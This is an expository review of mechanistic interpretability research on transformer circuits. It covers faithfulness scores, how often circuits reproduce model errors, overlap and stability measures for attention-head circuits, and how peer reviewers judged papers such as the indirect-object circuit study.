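If the model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 1 in 7,000. In the ten cases where the indirect-object circuit matched the model worst, the model predicted the right name and the circuit predicted the subject's name instead, usually with high confidence. The prompts were ordinary, such as one about Jacob giving a necklace to Stephen.

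The circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", two of the eight objects in the task. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. That can't fully explain the failures, because four of the ten worst cases with free pairing involved a basketball. But the object clearly affects the circuit's performance, even though it has no role in the three-step algorithm. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues later found that information from the object word contributes to GPT-2 small's errors.

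Some of the worst cases reflect the replacement prompt more than the circuit. With free pairing, seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same replacement, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often answered "file" even though the word did not appear in the task prompt. The matched results are therefore a fairer test of the original claims. The greater-than circuit does well on that test, since its top answers were all permissible years even in its ten worst cases.

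A maximum also tends to grow as researchers test more prompts, so maxima from studies with different sample sizes aren't comparable. Percentiles avoid this problem. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

### The model's own mistakes

A natural set of hard prompts consists of those the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of the indirect-object circuit's missing errors came up earlier, also tested circuits from three automated searches. ACDC deletes connections that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. These are the results under mean ablation:

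| Indirect-object circuit | Size | Faithfulness score | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-traced circuit scores 96% here instead of 87%, partly because Zhang and colleagues subtract the score of a fully ablated model. All three automated searches used a better measure, selecting for a match to the model's whole output distribution, even on prompts the model got wrong, but this did not solve the problem.

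In the docstring task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's errors. The hand-traced circuit scored 102% and reproduced 36% of the errors, while an EAP-IG circuit scored 65% and reproduced 69%. On prompts that the model got right, however, the EAP-IG circuit agreed with the model 66% of the time, compared with 77% for the hand-traced circuit.

One possible explanation is that the prompts used in the search include too few errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice science questions. One Gemma model answered 38% of the search prompts incorrectly, but a circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors. In an ACDC search for the indirect-object task, giving errors half of the total weight raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct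 answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Another explanation is that models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, so any small disturbance flips the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of a Llama model's connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. Near ties therefore explained the gap between errors and correct answers on those questions. In the indirect-object task, a gap remained between errors and equally close correct answers for every circuit they tested.

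A circuit can also reproduce more errors simply by making more errors itself. With two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues switched the hand-traced circuit from mean to resample ablation, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 15.2% to 40.6%, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Their extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors on new prompts. To check that it wasn't just making more errors, they compared it with the original circuit plus a constant bias towards the subject's name. The biased circuit lost as many correct answers but reproduced only 20.4% of errors, so the extension captured something about which prompts cause errors.

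Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes the task, not how it fails. This is a fair defence of the original circuit as long as the claim is limited to the model's successes. It doesn't justify using the circuit to diagnose a mistake, because the circuit gives the right answer on most prompts that the model gets wrong.

### Scores that rank the worse circuit higher

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that the more faithful of two equally large circuits can perform worse on new prompts, and measured how often this happens. The researchers judged circuits by how often they gave the same answers as the intact model on 100 new prompts, in a keep-only test with resample ablation. For the greater-than task, any permissible year counts. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on this test.

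To rule out faults in the search methods, the researchers first made their own candidates. They took published circuits and swapped some components for others, from a single one up to 75%, keeping the size constant. They then scored every candidate by KL divergence on a separate set of 100 prompts. The table gives the share of pairs misranked, with the average loss in agreement among those pairs in brackets, in percentage points:

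| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym completion | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Zero ablation did no better than chance on the greater-than task, where chance would misrank half the pairs. In one small model that researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, zero ablation ranked an altered version of the circuit above the correct one in 71.7% of comparisons. The altered versions it ranked higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the correct circuit did.

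Misranking was more common among circuits from real search methods. On the same four tasks, it affected 18.0% of pairs with resample ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Changing the measure made little difference. With resample ablation, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the difference in probability misranked 17.6%. Across all three types of ablation, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, although the loss was 5 points or more in only 144 of these.

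The standard of comparison uses resample ablation, so part of the disagreement under mean and zero ablation arises simply because different replacements give different results. The resample results don't have this problem, but the average loss for each search method was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. With 100 test prompts, some differences that small could be due to chance. The study is therefore strong evidence against choosing circuits by zero ablation, but weaker evidence against faithfulness scores in general.

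The researchers attribute these misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components that remain in a circuit receive unusual inputs from the replaced parts, and one circuit may score higher only because it works better with those inputs. To test this, they took 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored normal signals on some connections outside both circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough.

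The search covered up to 50 sets of connections per case, so each ranking had many chances to flip. But the same set had to work on new prompts, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A useful control would measure how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

### Scoring a whole range of sizes

To compare search methods without choosing one cut-off, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness score of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, they define two summaries:

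CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A high CPR and a low CMD are good. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what harms its performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) repeats this advice.

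In October 2026, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues added a third summary, the circuit recognition score (CRS), in "Slaying the Hydra":

CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, f(kⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. Scores above 1 count as 1.

Three invented rankings show how the summaries differ. The first gives a circuit that matches the model once it has 10% of the connections, the second gives one that overshoots the model between 10% and 50%, and the third gives one that matches the model from 1% onwards.

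| Ranking | f below 1% | f from 1% to 10% | f from 10% to 50% | f above 50% | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Overshoot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Early match | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.83 |

The overshooting ranking is the best of the three by CPR and the worst by CMD. CRS scores it the same as the late match, because the cap removes the excess. CRS also gives the early match a clear lead, whereas its improvement in small circuits barely changes CPR and CMD. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range those two measures cover, although they are the circuits that people can hope to understand.

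Real rankings show the same conflicts. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered much of the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovered nothing until circuit size reached about 1% and later overshot. The second scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

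They also compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB, and the better method depended on the score used. Matryoshka Attribution had the better CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot, and the better CRS for faithfulness, because its scores rose earlier. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92.

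*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that oppose the right answer. Suppose that four heads each add 1.5 to a model's logit difference and a fifth subtracts 2, for a total of 4. A method that ranks heads by the size of their effect puts the opposing head first. As heads are added to the circuit in that order, its faithfulness rises from −50% through −12.5%, 25% and 62.5% to 100%. If the opposing head is ranked last, the values are 37.5%, 75%, 112.5%, 150% and 100%. The average distance from 100% is 75 percentage points for the first ranking and 30 for the second. CMD favours the smaller distance, so it scores the second ranking better even though that ranking puts the most influential head last.

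## Overlap between circuits and the thresholds that define it

Besides scoring a circuit's faithfulness to the model, researchers compare circuits with one another by counting the components they share. If the circuits for two tasks overlap heavily, they may conclude that the model handles both tasks with one mechanism. If a second search on the same task returns nearly the same heads, they may conclude that the search found something real. Both inferences depend on how much overlap would occur by chance and on the thresholds used to decide which heads belong to a circuit.

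### What chance alone gives

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two sets share divided by the number in either set. Suppose someone draws two sets of k heads at random from a model with N heads. Each head in one set has a k/N chance of being in the other, so on average:

heads shared = k · k/N = k²/N

Jaccard index ≈ (k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this gives:

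| Heads in each set (k) | Shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance | Shared heads needed for an index of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.07 | 9.2 |
| 40 | 11.1 | 0.16 | 18.5 |
| 72 | 36.0 | 0.33 | 33.2 |
| 100 | 69.4 | 0.53 | Always exceeded |

A rule that counts any index above 0.3 as substantial overlap is therefore strict for small circuits and meaningless for large ones. Two circuits of 20 heads need more than three times the overlap expected by chance to pass, while two random sets of 72 heads pass about four times in five. Two sets of 100 always pass, because with only 144 heads in total they must share at least 56.

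When two sets of equal size partly overlap, their Jaccard index is also lower than the fraction of heads they share. An index of J means that they share 2J/(1 + J) of their heads, so sets with an index of 0.56 share 72%. Kadir and Sonntag's lists of 100 visual heads often shared about half their heads, which would give an index of about 0.33, compared with 0.05 by chance.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test whether an overlap exceeds chance with the hypergeometric distribution. For two sets of k heads, the probability of sharing exactly s is

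P(s) = C(k, s) · C(N − k, k − s) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one gives a p-value.

This test assumes that every component is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is seldom true. If two searches select heads only from the last six layers of GPT-2 small, they draw from 72 heads rather than 144. Two random sets of 20 would then share 5.6 heads on average instead of 2.8. A significant result may therefore mean only that both searches select from the same layers. Layer-matched controls address the same problem in knockout experiments.

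### Early evidence of reuse across tasks

Much of the interest in overlap goes back to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). Critics had complained that each circuit explained only one narrow task. Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with a coloured-objects task, in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They traced both circuits in GPT-2 Medium by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage.

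Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads and shared 25 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random sets of that size would share about two of the model's 384 heads. The indirect-object circuit also had three S-Inhibition heads and a Negative Name Mover, while the coloured-objects circuit had three heads that attend to the object being asked about. In both tasks, the model uses a repeated word to decide what to copy, but the word marks the name to avoid in the indirect-object task and the item to look up in the coloured-objects task.

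Circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped much less. Only three of the 18 components in the model's greater-than circuit were also in the indirect-object circuit. For naming a country's capital, the overlap was 4 of 16, but those four were among the seven heads that write the answer. Some of the heads that copy names and colours therefore also help to produce capitals, which suggests that they have a fairly general copying function.

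Merullo and colleagues also tested the overlap by intervening on the model. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the coloured-objects prompts right, and its S-Inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers made those heads and the Negative Name Mover act as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise is limited evidence, because the researchers had to direct the heads at the wrong colours. The better evidence is that the later copying heads then paid less attention to those colours, as the account of the indirect-object circuit predicts.

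The overlap was smaller in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, several heads that mattered for indirect objects in GPT-2 XL played the same role for coloured objects but ranked outside the top ten. Four copied the words they attended to, and one lowered those words' logits. Low overlap at one cut-off is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

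### Overlap as a guide to faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts how well one task's circuit performs another task. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness score of at least 85%. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, then ran each circuit on the other's task.

Every pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 for heads and MLPs, but the index was often only 0.05 to 0.15 for connections. The overlap in connections may still be more impressive, because two random circuits would have an index of 0.25 if each contained 40% of a model's components, but only about 0.005 if each contained 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections.

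Overall, overlap predicted faithfulness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. Most of that comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely do each other's tasks. In the middle range, overlap was a poor guide:

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard index (components) | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a capital; category of a word ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | 0.58 | 0.61 one way, 0.20 the other |
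| Greater-than with prices; greater-than with number sequences | 0.64 | High both ways |

The category-naming circuit performed moderately well at naming countries, but the country-naming circuit performed badly at naming categories. The Jaccard index can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. Hanna and colleagues also tried an asymmetric measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. It reflected the large size of the category-naming circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as the greater-than and category-naming circuits.

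Overlap can also be a poor guide to faithfulness within a single task. Researchers used a fast gradient-based search to find the smallest indirect-object circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-traced one. Its faithfulness was 0%, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than scored 51%. Overlap counts every component and connection equally, although some matter far more than others. In a subject–verb agreement task, for example, the circuits from the fast search were completely unfaithful until they included about 1,000 connections, partly because the search had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP.

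### Consensus thresholds

Comparing circuits requires a definition of a task's circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block separately on each of 1,000 prompts per task, and kept the top K% as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a share P of the prompts' circuits, where P is the consensus threshold.

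They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. They scored components with EAP-IG and with RelP (relevance patching), which changes how the gradient passes back through the model so that the scores better approximate real patching.

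Their measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of |task circuit ∩ prompt's circuit| / |prompt's circuit|

With K at 10% and EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% at a threshold of 50%, meaning a component had to appear in half of the prompts' circuits. Mean reuse was 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and 38.5% at 100%. Someone could therefore use the same data to report that nearly nine-tenths of a circuit recurs from prompt to prompt, or less than two-fifths. RelP gave a median of 78.4% at the 50% threshold. Enlarging the circuits by setting K to 30% raised the EAP-IG median at that threshold to 98.0%.

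Measured reuse can change abruptly with the consensus threshold. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit at 10% has 24 components. Suppose that each prompt's circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks chosen at random. Each block would then appear in about 92% of the circuits. For the same circuits, reuse would be 100% at a consensus threshold of 85% and zero at a threshold of 100%.

High reuse also doesn't show that the recurring components carry out the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training, with K at 10% and a consensus threshold of 95%. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67%, and was no higher than 26% for most of the main phase of training. During that phase, the model remained close to chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions, so its circuits for those tasks were most consistent before it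 could do them.

### Removing another task's circuit

To find out whether a circuit belongs to its task, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing it with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. For task A, the specificity gap is

gap = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

This differs from the specificity measure of Barez and colleagues, which keeps the circuit fixed and changes the task, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose removing task A's circuit lowers the score on A by 60 points and on B by only 5. Suppose also that B's circuit contains all of A's and more, so removing it also lowers the score on A by 60 points. The gap between the two circuits' effects on A is then zero, although removing A's circuit harms A 12 times as much as B.

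With K at 10% and P at 50%, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. The averages conceal a large difference between models:

| Model | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 |

The two Gemma models account for almost all of RelP's advantage. In the other three models, removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own circuit, whichever method had selected the circuits.

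They also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components unique to one task, this time keeping only those that appeared on every prompt. Removing the shared components hurt performance most on every task except addition. Removing the unique components typically hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, whose unique components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

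These results are strong evidence against treating such circuits as task-specific, but they mainly concern MLP blocks. EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models are 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Two circuits of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index can't fall below 0.85. Knocking out nearly all of a model's MLP blocks probably also ruins it for any task, so removing a task's own circuit couldn't do more damage than removing another task's. The results for smaller circuits are consistent with this explanation, since the addition circuit was specific in most models with K at 1%.

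Heads make up 51% to 74% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of the overlap between heads alone. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit has about 57 components, including all 28 MLP blocks and 29 heads. It shares an average of 26 components with another task's circuit. The other circuits contain about 18 MLP blocks each, all of which are also in the addition circuit, so about 8 of the 26 shared components are heads. The Jaccard index is therefore about 0.13 for heads alone, compared with 0.29 for all components. Fewer than two heads would be shared by chance, so the heads do overlap, but much less than the figures for all components suggest.

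The study removed heads and MLP blocks together, so it can't show whether a circuit of heads alone would be specific. Using smaller units gave a different result. Circuits of individual MLP neurons had gaps of 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. However, median reuse at the 50% threshold was only 3.9% and 4.5%, so the neurons that mattered varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

### Same task, different method

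In the same study, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task and model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more when the same method found them, averaging 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP. The method would therefore be a better guide to a circuit's contents than the task, which is a reason for caution about using overlap to confirm a discovery.

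EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, many of them the same regardless of the task, which explains part of this. The two methods also rank components differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same prompt. Two runs of one method share its biases, so agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. For example, Franco and colleagues recovered much of the indirect-object circuit without patching.

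Thresholds can also affect comparisons between tasks. In *K-MSHC*, which looked only at heads, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters for heads that help to separate right from wrong statements about grammar, arithmetic and word problems. They ran the search 20 times and compared the heads at three thresholds for how often a head had to be selected. At the loosest threshold, grammar and arithmetic overlapped the most, by about 20%. At the middle threshold, arithmetic and word problems overlapped the most, by about 10%, compared with about 9% for the next pair. At the strictest threshold, hardly any heads overlapped.

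Chowdhary and colleagues infer that grammar and arithmetic share many weak heads, while arithmetic and word problems share stronger ones. The evidence is thin because it rests on a difference of one percentage point and has no chance baseline. Stricter thresholds leave fewer heads, which by itself lowers the expected overlap. If the three thresholds keep the top 50%, 25% and 5% of all heads, chance would give overlaps of 33%, 14% and 3%, and the reported figures would be no higher. The heads also varied between runs, which the researchers attribute to several circuits that work equally well.

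### Stability when the prompts change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies between samples. They reran EAP-IG on newly generated prompts, paraphrases and 100 bootstrap samples, which draw prompts from the original set with replacement. Averaged over models and tasks, the Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.790 for new prompts, 0.799 for paraphrases and 0.561 for bootstrap samples.

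It is odd that redrawing the same prompts should change a circuit more than writing new ones. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the others, so it contains less information. The detailed results suggest another. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's:

| Task and model | Jaccard index, bootstrap | Jaccard index, new prompts | Mismatches, bootstrap | Mismatches, new prompts |
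|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |

Llama's bootstrap circuits for indirect objects failed to match the model on two-thirds of prompts. Their low overlap is partly due to comparing circuits that don't work, so it is weak evidence about the stability of good ones. The greater-than circuits are better evidence of instability, since they matched the model about equally well in both conditions and still varied a great deal under the bootstrap.

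Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, even when they measured each effect exactly by patching, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error to about 5% of the mean, which can change the order of connections near the cut-off without displacing the strongest ones. EAP, the simpler gradient method that EAP-IG improves on, was noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

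Changing the search settings had larger effects. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, two greater-than circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086, although each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36. In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied several settings at once and produced 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and the most common connection appeared in 92%. The circuits seem more like variations around a stable core than arbitrary sets of connections.

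They tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Random sets reach 0.8 only if they contain about 89% of all components, so chance overlap is not a concern at that level. However, general-purpose components could meet the threshold on any task. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG returned identical circuits for the Boolean logic and indirect object tasks.

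### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, replace such measurements with a mathematical guarantee. Their method can be applied on top of any circuit search:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability d, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%, and exclude it if its rate is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise, abstain, which leaves the component out of the circuit.

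The guarantee covers any r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, deletes or replaces one prompt:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

If someone changes r prompts, a run is unaffected when its deletions remove all of them, which happens with probability dʳ. The selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − dʳ. The formula gives the largest r for which a rate of τ would still be at least one half after the largest possible fall.

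| Prompts deleted in each run | Changes covered (τ = 95%) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 59 |

Covering more changes requires a search that works on very few prompts. With a dataset of 1,000 prompts, a guarantee against 59 changes would mean running each search on about ten prompts. The formula ensures that the search would still select a certified component in most runs, but the component might no longer clear the 95% threshold. A component on which the method abstained could also qualify after the changes, so the list may change.

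Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. The certified circuits matched the ordinary circuits' best accuracy with 58% fewer connections on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. Anani and colleagues tuned d and τ for each task and reported the best setting, which probably overstates the certified circuits' advantage. The indirect-object circuit still contained more than 4,000 connections, about 13% of the model's total.

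The guarantee applies to one model, one search method and one group of settings. It doesn't cover switching from EAP-IG to RelP, changing the replacement value, or paraphrasing the prompts, which would change every item in the dataset. It also doesn't establish what a component does. It can't show whether other tasks need the component equally, since an MLP block that every task depends on would be easy to certify.

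### Shared mechanism or general-purpose components

High overlap between two tasks has two main explanations. The tasks may share a mechanism that most other tasks don't use, or both circuits may consist largely of components that the model needs for nearly everything. Removing the shared components and testing other tasks can distinguish them. In this invented example, the figures are percentage points of accuracy lost:

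| Explanation | Task A | Task B | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 50 | 45 | 3 |
| General-purpose components | 50 | 45 | 48 |

The Jaccard index could be identical in both rows. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other's task, but that test is less decisive because a large circuit with many general-purpose components may do well on many tasks. If the removed set is too large, every task will fail simply because the model no longer works.

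The choice of unrelated tasks also matters. Li and colleagues selected heads on prompts made of symbols and found that these heads also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. They interpret this as partial reuse, but both kinds of prompt required a yes-or-no answer. The shared heads could be evaluating the evidence or only preparing a "yes" or "no". A control task with yes-or-no answers but no evidence to evaluate would help separate these possibilities.

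Even a clear result from such a test would not show what the shared heads do. Merullo and colleagues addressed that question more directly by changing the signal from the S-Inhibition heads.

Each explanation may fit some heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head, L4H10, puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it does little with the prompt's content. Another, L15H18, looks more like part of a mechanism. From the end of the prompt, it puts 47% of its attention on the names in the indirect-object task, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic and 34% on the digits in addition. If it retrieves whatever the current task requires, a knockout study of indirect objects could correctly show that the model needs this head to find the names,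 but it would be wrong to conclude that the head is specific to indirect objects.

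## How peer reviewers have judged head-circuit claims

Researchers found many of the weaknesses in the indirect-object circuit only after the paper describing it had passed peer review and been published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Accounts of that review and public reviews of a few other papers make it possible to compare what reviewers noticed with what later tests showed.

### The indirect-object paper at ICLR 2023

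A researcher who helped with the rebuttals later said that one reviewer objected to how Wang and colleagues defined their task. They had written that the model should complete the sentence with "Mary", but their main measure was whether it preferred "Mary" to "John", which is easier. Their preprint of 1 November 2022 still has the disputed definition. The wording matters because GPT-2 small almost always preferred the right name to the wrong one, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Since the wrong name was far less likely than the right one, most of the remaining probability must have gone to words that were neither name. The circuit was an explanation only of the choice between the two names, although the definition implied an explanation of the whole prediction.

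The same reviewer also questioned averaging the logit difference, which can hide mismatches on individual prompts. The program chairs, who oversee the conference's reviewing, asked for a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and told the authors to justify their claims or stop overstating them.

According to the same account, the authors clarified the definition near the end of the process and toned down several other strong claims, but kept the average as their main score. The researcher who helped with the rebuttals defended that choice but thought the reviewer's objections were correct, and ended up with a better opinion of peer review. Another researcher, who considered the paper among the best interpretability work of 2022, guessed that trying to satisfy reviewers had made it harder to read.

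The conference's website shows little of the softer wording. In the abstract there, Wang and colleagues still write that the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the abstract of the November preprint. They also used the phrase in their 2022 workshop abstract, so it is probably left over from an early draft, like the count of 28 heads.

Other problems remained after the review. The main faithfulness test kept whole heads, although the paper described a circuit of particular connections. A reviewer could have noticed this mismatch from the description of the method, but Miller and colleagues did not show how much it mattered until 2024. Reviewers could not have asked for causal scrubbing, because its inventors developed it partly in response to this paper. They also had few papers to compare this one with. The researcher who described the review counts the paper as one of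 the first two on mechanistic interpretability at a leading conference.

### The claim that one head is enough

Reviewers had assessed claims about removing attention heads before anyone published the indirect-object circuit. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a translation model and from BERT, a language model often used to classify text. They reported in the abstract that many heads could be removed with little loss in performance, and that "some layers can even be reduced to a single head".

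The second claim rests on a test described in AIhub's *Are sixteen heads really better than one?* (2020), a summary of the work. The test removed all but one of a layer's heads, left the other layers intact and measured the change in the test score. In layers 2, 3 and 10 of a model with 12 heads per layer, at least one head could do as well alone as all 12 together.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), the first reviewer praised the experiments but objected to the "soundbite" that some layers can be reduced to a single head. The authors had used the test set to choose the best head in each layer, and they had reduced only one layer at a time. The reviewer concluded that about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could safely be removed, and called this result "much less surprising and exciting".

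For their reply, the authors chose the heads on one dataset and measured the effect on another. In more than half of the translation model's layers, keeping only one head chosen this way did not significantly change translation quality. One head was much less adequate where the model attends to the sentence it is translating. Keeping only one in the last such layer lowered the score on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality, by 18.89 points. The authors promised to clarify the claim about single heads in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. The reviewer found the new results "very comforting" and raised the paper's score.

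The reply resolved the first objection but not the second. Even if each of several layers can be reduced to one head on its own, the model may fail when all of them are reduced together, because heads in one layer may compensate for losses in another. In the published abstract, Michel and colleagues still wrote that some layers could be reduced to a single head, without mentioning that they had tested the layers one at a time. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summarizes the reviews, contains the same claim without that qualification.

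The second reviewer asked for more datasets and for models trained with different numbers of heads. The authors added four datasets but did not mention training other models. The reviewer was also puzzled that removing heads in order of their measured effect on accuracy or BLEU worked worse than removing them in order of the paper's own importance score. This was a good question, since interactions between heads could explain the result, but the authors did not address it in their reply.

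### A dispute over causal assumptions

A year later, NeurIPS reviewed a study by Vig and colleagues of gender bias in GPT-2. The researchers changed prompts to reverse a gender stereotype, then measured how much of the resulting change in the model's output passed through particular neurons and attention heads. This approach, called causal mediation analysis, is a forerunner of the path patching used to find the indirect-object circuit.

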